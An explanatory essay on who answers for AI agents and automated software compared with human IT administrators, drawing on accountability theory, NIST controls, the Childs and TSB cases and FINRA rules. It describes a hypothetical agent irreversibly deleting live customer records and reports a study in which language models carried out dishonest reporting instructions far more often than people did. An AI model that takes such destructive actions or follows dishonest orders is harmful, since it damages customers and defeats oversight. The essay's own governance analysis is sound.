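# Accountability for automated software and for human IT administrators

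## What accountability requires of a person or a program

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. Organisations depend on this relation to govern their administrators, the IT staff who can change systems, data or other people's access. Personal logins, limited permissions, logs, reviews and disciplinary rules help somebody find out afterwards who did what and ask why.

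Automated software, meaning any program that acts without a person approving each step, now does much of the work of IT administrators. It deletes files, issues refunds, grants access and restarts servers. Some programs follow rules that a programmer wrote years ago, and others use a language model to choose each step. An employer can question, discipline or dismiss an administrator but has no clearly meaningful way to do the same to a program. An organisation that gives administrators' work to software therefore has to decide who is accountable for what the software does.

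### One deletion in two versions

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's online shop runs on a production database, the live one that orders and deliveries depend on. An administrator with privileged access, meaning permissions beyond an ordinary user's, sets out to delete old test data. She mistakes the live database for the test copy and deletes a table of 40,000 customer records. The retailer loses $300,000 in data recovery costs and lost sales, and its customers and suppliers lose another $120,000.

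In the other version, the retailer gives the clean-up to an AI agent, software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. The company that sold the agent is its provider, and the retailer, which uses it, is its deployer. The agent works through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. An employee types a request to remove unused test data, and the agent runs the same command on the same table, causing the same losses.

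People who govern AI in large companies already worry about this sort of accident. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) lists irreversible database deletion among the possible results of letting agents inherit broad permissions. It also points out that an agent can act on misinformation without a human, unlike a language model by itself, which needs a human to act on its output.

The next morning the administrator's manager asks her to explain, but it is much less clear whom to ask in the agent's case.

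### Bovens' model of accountability

Much of the recent writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, devised to establish whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anybody. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a manager, an auditor, a regulator or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

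For the administrator, the forum is her manager. She has to report that she ran the command, when she ran it, and who asked her to. The manager can ask why she did not check which database she had open, and can find her answer unsatisfactory. The manager might then judge that she made an honest mistake because the screen was confusing, or that she was careless, and can do nothing, warn her, remove her access or dismiss her. She may also have to answer to an auditor, who will want to know whether she followed procedure, and to a court, which will decide whether somebody owes compensation. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own criteria.

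Scholars have disagreed about whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks it does, since without it the actor merely hands over information. The possibility is enough, so a manager who listens to the administrator's explanation and decides not to punish her has still held her to account. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress, and because forums also approve and reward.

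This narrow definition excludes transparency and control, which vendors and engineers readily offer as accountability. The retailer could publish every log the agent produced without any particular forum examining them. Orders, permissions and incentives direct conduct, but they do not require anyone to explain it. If the retailer withdrew the agent's permission to delete tables, that would be sensible, but nobody would have accounted for the 40,000 records. Accountability does affect future conduct, which Bovens attributes to actors anticipating a forum's bad opinion and adjusting. An administrator who knows that her manager reads the logs will check more carefully which database she has open.

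The outsiders who lost $120,000 don't fit easily into this account of manager and employee. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Agent accountability is what a delegate, or "agent", owes to the party that delegated the task. Forensic accountability means tracing a harm back to whoever should take the blame. The administrator owes her employer agent accountability under her contract. The customers and suppliers delegated nothing to her, and they want forensic accountability. An organisation can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists have found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

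### Which parts of the model a program can supply

Automated software comes in at least three kinds, and they differ in how much of an account anyone can get out of them.

Fixed-rule code embedded in a product is the oldest kind of automated software. Suppose a retailer's database product contains a routine that deletes any table nobody has opened for a year. Joshua Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) describes the usual engineering practice, in which people decide on a rule, write it down as requirements, build the system to match and verify that it does. In principle, then, the explanation for any deletion exists before the deletion happens, in documents and code that people wrote.

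Being able to trace a failure does not guarantee that anyone answers for it. Kroll's main example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, a routine that had no use after lift-off crashed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The standby and active units were running the same computation, so both failed. The guidance software then treated bad data as a real deviation from course and swung the nozzles to their limit. The rocket broke up and destroyed itself, with direct losses of about $370 million. The inquiry could trace the whole chain of events, but no individual or part of the development team bore direct responsibility.

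A learned model's decisions are harder to explain. The retailer might use a model to score each table by how likely the business is to need it again, and a script to delete the lowest-scoring tables. The model's rule comes from training on past examples rather than from a person writing it, and Kroll observes that such rules escape even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they construct themselves. Analysts can rerun the model with altered inputs and see what changes, but they may never find the kind of reason that the administrator can give.

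An AI agent can answer questions about what it did, but its explanation is further text from the same model, and nothing ensures that it describes what actually led to the deletion. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, complains that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. A conversational agent may only appear to resolve the first two complaints. If a manager catches the administrator in an inconsistency, he can draw conclusions about her honesty, whereas an inconsistency in the agent's replies may show only that the model produces different text on different runs.

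| Part of Bovens' model | Fixed-rule code in a product | Learned model that decides | AI agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about conduct | Log entries, if programmers provided for them | Inputs, scores and outputs | Instructions, outputs and a list of actions taken |
| Explanation | Present in the requirements and code | Partial, through analysis from outside | Fluent text of uncertain accuracy |
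| Replies to questions | None; engineers reply | None; analysts reply | Yes, in form |
| Obligation to explain | None | None | None |
| Consequences | People can stop, rewrite or delete it | People can stop, retrain or delete it | People can stop it, cut its access or delete it |

Any kind of program can leave records, and people can stop it, but it owns nothing and has no legal duties. Its records cover only part of what a forum needs. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which describe how it ran, and records about a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, tested and deployed it. The agent's log can contain the delete command. The retailer's reason for giving a clean-up tool access to live customer data belongs in the records about the system, and a person has to have written it down.

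### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which explain why computerisation tends to leave harms that nobody answers for. In her account, people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. Each barrier makes it harder to tell who caused the harm or who was at fault, or lets those who are to blame avoid answering for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper and colleagues (2022) applied her list to machine learning and found that the barriers largely remain and that some are worse.

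**Many hands.** In the retailer's case, the provider built the agent, one engineer set up its service account, another connected it to the live database, and an employee typed the request. Each can blame the others. Machine learning involves more people at every stage, from those who formulate the problem and choose the data to those who train, compare and monitor the models. Developers also build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many people, which adds to the difficulty. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harms through all these contributions a technical challenge that can be addressed, which is a more hopeful view than much of the commentary takes.

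**Bugs.** The provider says that language models sometimes misread instructions and that every customer should expect it. Nissenbaum criticised the habit of treating errors as a natural hazard of software. The excuse has become more plausible with statistical systems, because some error is inherent in them. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate, whose developers can describe any missed tumour as expected. But an error stops counting as inevitable once better tools exist to catch it, and failing to catch it then begins to look like negligence.

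**The computer as scapegoat.** The retailer's incident note reads "The AI deleted the table", and the inquiry stops there. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting. In machine learning, people can also blame a mathematical guarantee or chance. Developers point out that a system stayed within its stated margin of error, without acknowledging that someone decided the margin was acceptable. Cooper and colleagues dislike even the phrase "accountable algorithms" because they think it shifts responsibility from developers, owners and operators to the technology.

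**Ownership without liability.** Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, or exposure to a penalty for it. The provider's terms disclaim liability for the whole $420,000, while the provider keeps the agent's workings as its property. Cooper and colleagues find the same combination among sellers of machine-learning systems, who cite trade secrets to refuse independent auditors. Some manufacturers also blame the user for misusing the product, a sort of scapegoating in which a human is blamed instead of the computer.

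Cooper and colleagues use examples to show how blame can end up falling on no one, but they do not count cases, so their argument does not establish how often this happens.

### Whether software can itself be the accountable actor

Holding the software itself accountable might seem to avoid the problems of finding the right people. The usual argument that this cannot work goes roughly as follows.

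1. An accountable actor owes a forum an explanation, and may face consequences if the forum finds its conduct wanting.
2. To owe an explanation is to have a duty, and a program has no duties.
3. A consequence holds an actor to account only if the actor feels it.
4. A program feels nothing, whether people switch it off, rewrite it or delete it.
5. Software therefore cannot be an accountable actor, and "accountable software" can only mean software for whose conduct a forum can make people answer.

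The premise about duties holds under present law, which has not yet recognised any AI system as a legal person (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). But a legislature could change that by statute, so the argument depends heavily on the claims about consequences. Practitioners seem to find those claims obvious. One AI strategy adviser quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) doubted the point of punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

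Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the contrary view in 2004. According to Lechterman, they held that an artificial agent lacks the intentions needed for responsibility but can still be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Their view is coherent if accountability means only that someone can do something to the agent afterwards. Under Bovens' definition, modifying or deleting the agent looks much more like control. The retailer can delete the agent, just as it can scrap a faulty lock after a burglary, but scrapping the lock does not hold it accountable.

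A worse problem with the claim that the actor must feel the consequence is that it is false as stated, because companies do not feel anything either and still face consequences. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, points out that a corporation can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and be prosecuted and punished. Bovens readily counts organisations as actors, since a forum can then turn to the organisation directly without first working out which official did what. If a court makes the retailer pay $120,000 to the outsiders, it has imposed a consequence on an entity with no feelings.

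One answer is that people eventually feel a penalty imposed on a corporation. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes corporations as groups of humans and traces their decisions to human agents and shareholders. A penalty on the retailer reduces its owners' wealth and may lead to a director losing her job, and those people can change how the company behaves. Deleting the software agent has no comparable effect, except on people outside it.

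The other repair is to drop the requirement of feeling. Perhaps a fine works on a company because the company has assets, pursues goals that losing those assets would frustrate, and remains the same company long enough to pay. Software might one day meet these conditions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will have to give AI agents themselves incentives, because the humans behind them often lack information about the agents' true goals, while an agent with a reason to refrain from a harmful act can refrain. That would require dividing AI systems into distinct agents with stable, coherent goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they may cause, but concedes that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens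 another.

This second repair better explains why penalties work on companies, and it makes the conclusion about software depend on facts that could change. The conditions that make penalties work are not in place at the retailer. Its agent has no money, the retailer can run ten copies of it or replace the underlying model next month, and nobody has shown that the prospect of a penalty would change what it does with a database. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield (2026) asks what software would need to participate in accountability relationships and treats the answer as a set of research challenges still to be met.

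Making software the defendant too early also has a drawback. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public wish to punish AI, summarises the argument of Bryson and colleagues that corporations could shift responsibility onto an AI system whose punishment would serve no purpose. It also reports that Abbott and Sarch are more favourable, accepting that punishing AI might deter other developers and express condemnation, but that they too conclude the disadvantages outweigh these benefits.

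*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies, with 3,559 participants in total, in which people wanted to punish automated agents even though they attributed no mental state to them. The participants did not believe that the punishment would deter or bring retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents hold assets. A retailer might well satisfy its customers by announcing that it had deleted its agent, but it would still owe them an explanation from the software's owner, the named person in an organisation who answers for a piece of automated software.

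## How human IT administrators are held to account

The retailer's manager can question the administrator about the lost table only because the company checked her background, gave her an individual login and switched on the logs long before she opened the database. A common reference for such measures is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for US federal agencies and that many private companies also use. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for those agencies, publishes the current text, which NIST last changed in May 2026.

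### From hiring to departure

Control PS-3 in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* requires an organisation to screen people before authorising their access, and to screen them again in circumstances that the organisation defines. PS-6 requires people to sign an access agreement before they get access, and to sign again when the agreement changes. The retailer might therefore have checked the administrator's references and criminal record, and had her sign a promise to follow its procedure for changing live systems. If she skipped the procedure, her signature would be evidence that she had been told about it.

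She then gets an account. AC-2, in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, requires the organisation to specify who may use each account and with what privileges, and to monitor its use. AC-6 states the principle of least privilege, which is to give people only the access their tasks require. If the retailer had let her delete tables in the test database but only read the live one, her command would only have produced an error message. Administrators tend to collect broader permissions than this because they have to fix things in emergencies and don't want to wait for approval in the middle of the night.

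Under AC-5, which covers separation of duties, the organisation decides which duties different people should hold and sets their permissions to match. According to NIST's explanatory note, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, this is meant to make it harder for one person to do harm without an accomplice. NIST also recommends that the people who administer access should not administer the audit functions. Otherwise, an administrator could delete a table and then edit the log to hide it.

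Separation of duties does little to prevent honest mistakes. Dual authorisation, AC-3(2), would have helped more in the retailer's case. It requires two people to approve certain commands, so the mistake would have gone through only if the second person had also confused the databases. The control is in the catalogue, but FedRAMP doesn't include it in any of its baselines, the minimum sets of controls that cloud providers must meet.

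AC-6(9) requires the organisation to log the execution of privileged functions. AU-3, in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, requires each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. AU-10 also requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action, which security people call non-repudiation. According to NIST's guidance in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, this protects against senders who deny sending a message and signatories who deny signing. FedRAMP requires AU-10 only in Class D, its fullest baseline, so a provider in a lower class must log an administrator's command but need not be able to prove beyond dispute that she gave it. A retailer that takes card payments must also meet the card industry's standard, PCI DSS, whose requirement 10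 covers logging and monitoring, including every action by anyone with administrative access.

While an administrator is employed, AU-6 requires somebody to review the logs for unusual activity, and AC-6(7) requires somebody to check which privileges she still needs and remove the rest. If she breaks the rules, PS-8 requires a formal sanctions process, and the organisation must notify designated people of who is under sanction and why. The HIPAA Security Rule similarly requires American health-care organisations to apply appropriate sanctions to staff who breach security policy. Neither PS-8 nor the HIPAA rule sets penalties for particular breaches, so one employer could respond to a deletion with an informal warning and another could respond to the same deletion with dismissal, and both would comply.

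When an administrator leaves, NIST's control PS-4 requires the employer to disable her access within a set time, revoke her credentials, hold an exit interview, recover its property and keep access to whatever she controlled. NIST adds, in a note that Open Security Architecture reprints, that organisations sometimes consider disabling people's accounts before telling them they are being dismissed.

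Many of these controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, especially for how often and how quickly it must act. A company could, for example, specify that it reviews administrators' privileges once every five years. The catalogue therefore gives a good picture of what human accountability consists of, but little information about how strictly any particular employer practises it.

### Enforcement above the employer

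Unlike doctors or solicitors, administrators generally need no licence to work in Britain or the United States. A professional body can expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but the person can keep administering databases. Banking is a partial exception, because British regulators can fine a bank's senior managers personally.

The customers and suppliers who lost $120,000 would normally sue the retailer rather than the administrator, since courts generally hold employers liable for what staff do in the course of their work. The retailer could in principle try to recover its own $300,000 loss from the administrator, but few administrators could pay that much.

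Criminal liability depends partly on the administrator's state of mind. According to FindLaw, a prosecutor in a California computer crime case must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and without permission, so an accidental act is harder to prosecute. The retailer's administrator had permission to use the database and thought she was deleting test data, so she almost certainly committed no crime. Any penalty for carelessness would have to come from her employer.

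### The prosecution of Terry Childs

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department from 2003 until July 2008. He built FiberWAN, the network that gave city departments their email, databases and internet access. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how he became the only person able to administer it. By the spring of 2007 he had changed the passwords and was refusing to give them to the engineer who assisted him. He also kept the network's configurations in memory that empties when the power goes off, so a power cut or an attempt to reset a password would wipe them.

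On 9 July 2008 Childs's managers told him that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He falsely said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that did not work. The city could not administer its network until 21 July, when Childs, through his lawyer, gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

Prosecutors charged Childs with one count of disrupting or denying computer services, under section 502(c)(5) of the state's Penal Code, and three counts of illegally providing access through modems. The judge dismissed the modem counts before trial. On the remaining count, the jury found that Childs had knowingly and without permission disrupted computer services or denied them to an authorised user, and that the damage exceeded $200,000. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, two for the offence and two for the size of the loss, and later ordered him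 to pay the department $1,485,791. Police had seized $10,744 in cash from him, which went towards the debt and covered less than one per cent of it.

The network never went down during those twelve days, and the jury did not convict Childs of breaking into anything or destroying data. But the city could not repair the network, change it or connect new departments. Childs argued on appeal that the law was meant for hackers and that his case was an employment dispute. The court disagreed. According to Courthouse News, the judges reasoned that he had refused his supervisor's direct instruction to hand over information the city owned, and that no reasonable person in his place would have thought he had permission to refuse. Administrators therefore have authority over a system only as long as their employer allows it, however well they know the system.

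### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Childs went to prison for things he did himself, but a chief information officer mostly answers for other people's work. In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 for banks, makes such officers personally accountable. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks for safety and soundness, explains that each firm must allocate certain prescribed responsibilities to named senior managers. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's summary, the regime's Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires these managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements.

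Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. In December 2015 it decided to move to a new platform that SABIS, an IT subsidiary of TSB's new Spanish owner, would build and run. Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable.

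TSB moved its data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did systems in all 550 branches. The bank did not return to normal until December. The immediate causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) bases its case against Abarca on what he had done to find out whether the supplier was ready, and does not accuse him of introducing any of those faults.

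Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were still unfinished, and the letter relied on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which came with caveats. The PRA considered these assurances partly statements of good intention rather than fact. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. He did not attach the letter or check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller transfers.

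The PRA found that he had breached Conduct Rule 2 and set a penalty of £116,600, which it cut by 30 per cent to £81,620 because he agreed to settle. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority had already fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

The duty to take "reasonable steps" requires effort, so a disaster alone does not breach it. The PRA acknowledged that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date and that he believed no migration would happen until everything was ready. He fell short because he vouched for something he had not adequately checked. The same standard suits a manager who deploys software they did not write. If the retailer were a bank, its chief information officer might well have to show that she had asked who could delete live tables and had checked the answer, but she would not have to guarantee that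 nobody ever deleted the wrong table.

Regulators have used this power sparingly. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the Abarca fine as the first for breach of the senior manager conduct rules, seven years after the regime began. Mondaq's *Second fine by PRA for breach of Senior Manager Conduct Rules* reports that the PRA's second was against the former chief executive of Wyelands, another bank. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, so the small number of fines may understate how often managers have had to explain themselves. It also says the case left open whether a senior manager could be liable for conduct failings by subordinates.

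### Refusing a dishonest order

Childs should have obeyed the order he refused, but administrators can also refuse improper orders. Suppose the retailer's manager asks the administrator to remove some embarrassing entries from the log before the auditors arrive. She can decline and tell the auditors. None of the NIST controls described above provides for this, but organisations benefit from it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether machines would refuse as often as people do. Most of its 13 experiments used a die-roll task. A participant watches ten die rolls in private, reports the results and earns one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earns four extra cents. In the version that compares people with machines, 390 participants wrote instructions for reporting the rolls,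 some for a human and some for a machine. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to follow them, and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

When told to report honestly, people and models nearly always complied. When told to cheat outright, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent, while people often reported honestly and gave up the money. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, which suggests that it came from the agents rather than the wording.

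In a second set of experiments, which used a tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task.

The researchers then tried three warnings, or guardrails: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting it. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, or at the end of the user's request. Guardrails generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The flat prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best, but its drawback is that somebody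 has to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it. In the tax task, the specific reminder had no detectable effect when placed in the system prompt.

People also became less honest when they delegated to machines, and how much less depended on how they gave their instructions. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, to around half when they chose its training data, and to about 15 per cent when they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. A person who sets a dial can tell himself, and an investigator, that he never asked anybody to lie, and there will be no written instruction to show otherwise.

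These compliance rates are for four models from 2023 and 2024, and providers have released several generations since. Better training could raise refusal rates a great deal, and a repeat of the study might find no gap, but it would be unwise to assume this because the newer models in the study were harder to correct. GPT-4, the oldest, mostly stopped cheating under every guardrail in the die task, while the other three were more resistant. Köbis and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that developers may have optimised the later models to please users.

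Even if a model refused as often as a person, its provider could change that in the next release, whereas an employer cannot stop the administrator from refusing by changing a setting. The experiments also measured only refusal, not whether a model would report a dishonest order to anybody. They have little bearing on the retailer's accident, because asking for unused test data to be removed is not dishonest, and neither the administrator's conscience nor a model's training would give any reason to object.

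### Where the human regime fails

The controls depend on knowing who used an account, but organisations often let administrators share passwords. If three administrators use one login, the log shows only that one of them deleted a table. SP 800-53 lets organisations permit shared accounts on conditions that they define, and requires a process for changing the password when somebody leaves the group. Personal logins identify people more reliably, but not conclusively. Tampere University's *Accountability*, a course text on computer security, warns that evidence for disciplinary action is only as strong as the authentication behind it, since an attacker who has tricked a user or infected their machine can run commands in their name.

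San Francisco had the opposite problem: one man, Childs, held every password. The city had also applied several of the usual controls to him. Childs had several convictions but declared none on one form and only one on another. A sheriff's background check revealed his record in 2005, and the sheriff and Childs's supervisor agreed to let him work on the project anyway. In 2006 managers reminded the network engineers to track every change they made or face discipline. Childs later connected modems that let him enter the network without leaving a record.

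Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007 that only Childs had access. Tong knew that this put the network in danger, but he needed Childs to finish the project and feared that he would work less if challenged, so he did not pursue it. When Childs went on leave, he gave Tong the passwords in a sealed envelope, which Tong returned unopened to prove that he had not used them. The California Court of Appeal was reviewing a conviction, not the city's management, but the facts in its opinion suggest that the city's controls failed mainly because the people in charge of them depended on Childs.

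Problems with logs are harder to notice. Logs contain huge numbers of entries, most of which have nothing to do with security, so organisations need software to sort them, and someone still has to review what it picks out. Privacy law can also restrict what an employer may record about its staff, as Tampere University notes of Finland. A log that nobody reads does little to make an administrator careful, though it will still help after a database table has been deleted.

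Finally, blame tends to fall on junior staff. The log records who typed the command, but not who gave her permission to delete live tables or made the live and test databases look alike on the screen, so a sanctions process that begins with the log may punish only her. In the worst cases, an employer can punish people for faults that were never theirs, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its accounting software had produced. The senior managers regime counters this tendency by assigning responsibility to those at the top before anything goes wrong, but it applies only in financial services.

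### What each control relies on

Some of these controls work on anything that logs in, but others work only because the administrator wants to keep her job, savings or reputation.

| Control | What it relies on in a person | Whether a program has it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening (PS-3) | A past that says something about future conduct | Partly; people can test it, but an update may change how it behaves |
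| Signed rules (PS-6) | The ability to make a promise and be bound by it | No; people can only build rules in or add them to its instructions |
| Named account (AC-2) | One identifiable person behind each login | Only if people give each program its own account |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Nothing; the limit works from outside | Yes |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Independent judgement, and reluctance to join in wrongdoing | Doubtful where two programs run on the same model |
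| Logging of privileged actions (AC-6(9)) | Expecting that somebody may read the log | It can leave the record; nobody has shown that the record deters it |
| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | Somebody who would otherwise deny the act and must now answer for it | Evidence can tie an act to a program, but a person must answer |
| Access review (AC-6(7)) | A job whose needs a manager can describe | Yes, if somebody knows what the program is for |
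| Discipline (PS-8) | Wanting to keep a job, income and reputation | No |
| Removal of access (PS-4) | A known date of departure | People can revoke its credentials, but no resignation prompts them to |
| "Reasonable steps" duty | Foresight, and money to lose | No; it falls on a manager |
| Criminal law | Knowledge, intent and liberty | No |
| Refusing or reporting a bad order | Conscience, and willingness to pay for it | Some models refuse some orders, depending on training and instructions |

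## Deciding who answers for the software

Since the retailer can't usefully punish its AI agent, a person has to answer for what the agent does. The retailer should decide who that is before giving the agent any access, because once the customer table is gone, everyone involved will have a reason to suggest someone else.

### Choosing an owner

The retailer can choose the agent's owner in four steps.

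1. List everyone who designs, configures, authorises or operates the software, and everyone who can stop it, including people at other companies.
2. Test each of them for control, knowledge and resources. Can they change what the software does, or switch it off? Do they understand what it does and what it could damage? Do they have the time, staff and money to act on what they know?
3. Name one person who passes all three tests as the owner, and name a deputy who has the same powers when the owner is away. If nobody passes, give somebody what they lack or don't deploy the software.
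4. Repeat the exercise whenever one of these people leaves or changes jobs, and whenever the software changes version.

An agent should have only one owner, because two people who share the job can each assume that the other has checked its permissions. At the retailer, the list might look like this.

| Who | Part played | Control | Knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's engineers | Design the agent and choose its model | Over the model, but not over the retailer's permissions | Of the agent's usual faults, but not of the retailer's databases | Plenty, but they work for another company |
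| Engineer who set up the service account | Configures | Can change the account's permissions | Of the account | Little time |
| Engineer who connected the live database | Configures | Can disconnect it | Of the database | Little time |
| Employee who types requests | Operates | Over the wording of the request | May not know that the agent can reach live data | None |
| Head of database operations | Authorises, and can stop the agent | Over everything on the retailer's side | Of the databases; needs training on the agent | Staff and a budget |
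| Chief information officer | Approves the purchase | Over everything, but through other people | General | The most |

The head of database operations is the best candidate to answer for the software. Her deputy could be a senior administrator who is on call at night, when clean-up jobs tend to run.

The provider can't be the owner, because it doesn't control the retailer's permissions, but the owner depends on it for information. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that companies set terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts with outside providers, and ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If the provider can't supply them, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do. The retailer should also ask for notice before the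 provider changes the underlying model. Even if the contract made the provider pay for every loss, the retailer would still need someone who can turn the agent off at any hour.

### Licensing the people who design it

A regulator could instead focus on the people who make the software. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has done this for trading algorithms since 30 January 2017. Its *Regulatory Notice 16-21* requires people at member firms to pass the Series 57 examination and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or convertible debt. Anyone who supervises that work from day to day must do the same.

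Before the rule change, a trader who helped to design an algorithm had to register, but the developer who built it with him might not have had to. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2016) explains that the aim was for each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code, and can judge whether the algorithm will comply with the rules. If a head trader decides on a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that programs it, both must register, but a junior developer on the team presumably does not have to.

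The rule doesn't cover programs that only suggest trades, or routers that only pass whole orders to a market. It also doesn't cover outside companies that design algorithms and sell them to brokers. FINRA partly makes up for this by placing duties on the buyer. Anyone who directs an outside company in building a custom algorithm must register, and so must anyone who monitors an off-the-shelf algorithm the firm has bought. In both cases, the firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does.

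A similar rule for AI agents would not have required a licence for the engineer who connected the retailer's agent to the live database, because FINRA doesn't generally count integrating an algorithm into a firm's systems as design or development. It is also unclear what the examination would cover. The SEC notes that designers must meet the same standard of knowledge as ordinary traders, and that standard concerns securities rules. Brokers have many such rules, on matters like short selling and sham trades, but there is no equivalent for deleting old data.

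The retailer could borrow FINRA's definition of a significant modification, which is generally any change to the code that affects the strategy's logic. Switching to another supplier of market data usually doesn't count, while changing the benchmark that the strategy follows usually does. Giving an agent a new model, new standing instructions or a new tool should count, and should prompt the retailer to check that the agent's owner still understands it. The provider may make such a change without anyone at the retailer changing any code.

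### Executives, supervisors and supply chains

Another option is to hold a senior executive accountable, as Britain's senior managers regime does in banks. An executive has the authority to stop a project and the money to fix it. But she knows mostly what her subordinates and suppliers tell her, and at a company with hundreds of software agents she can't know much about any one of them.

Somebody closer to the work could supervise each agent. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. None of these three is quite enough. A supervising agent is another program that needs an owner. A department contains many people who can each blame a colleague. At the retailer, the human user would be the employee who typed the request, and that employee controls almost nothing.

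PwC Singapore, one of the framework's case studies, has a better arrangement for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system and for making sure humans oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and manages changes to its model, and the people who use the drafts check them. PwC also doesn't need to find a new owner when the technical team replaces an agent, because the owner is assigned to the task rather than to each agent.

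Responsibility can also be spread along the supply chain. IMDA divides the chain into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the companies that build agents, deployers and end users. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore observes that each party controls only part of the whole. There is therefore a case for sharing responsibility, since only the model's developer can retrain the model and only the retailer can change permissions on its database. But sharing can easily bring back the problem of many hands. IMDA avoids this by holding that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, whatever they agree with suppliers.

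These options work better together. The retailer needs an owner who knows the agent, an executive who answers for giving her enough authority and time, and a provider whose contract requires it to tell her what has changed.

### The responsibility gap

All these arrangements assume that it is fair to make a person answer for a machine's unpredictable actions. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it often isn't.

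1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose freely between alternatives.
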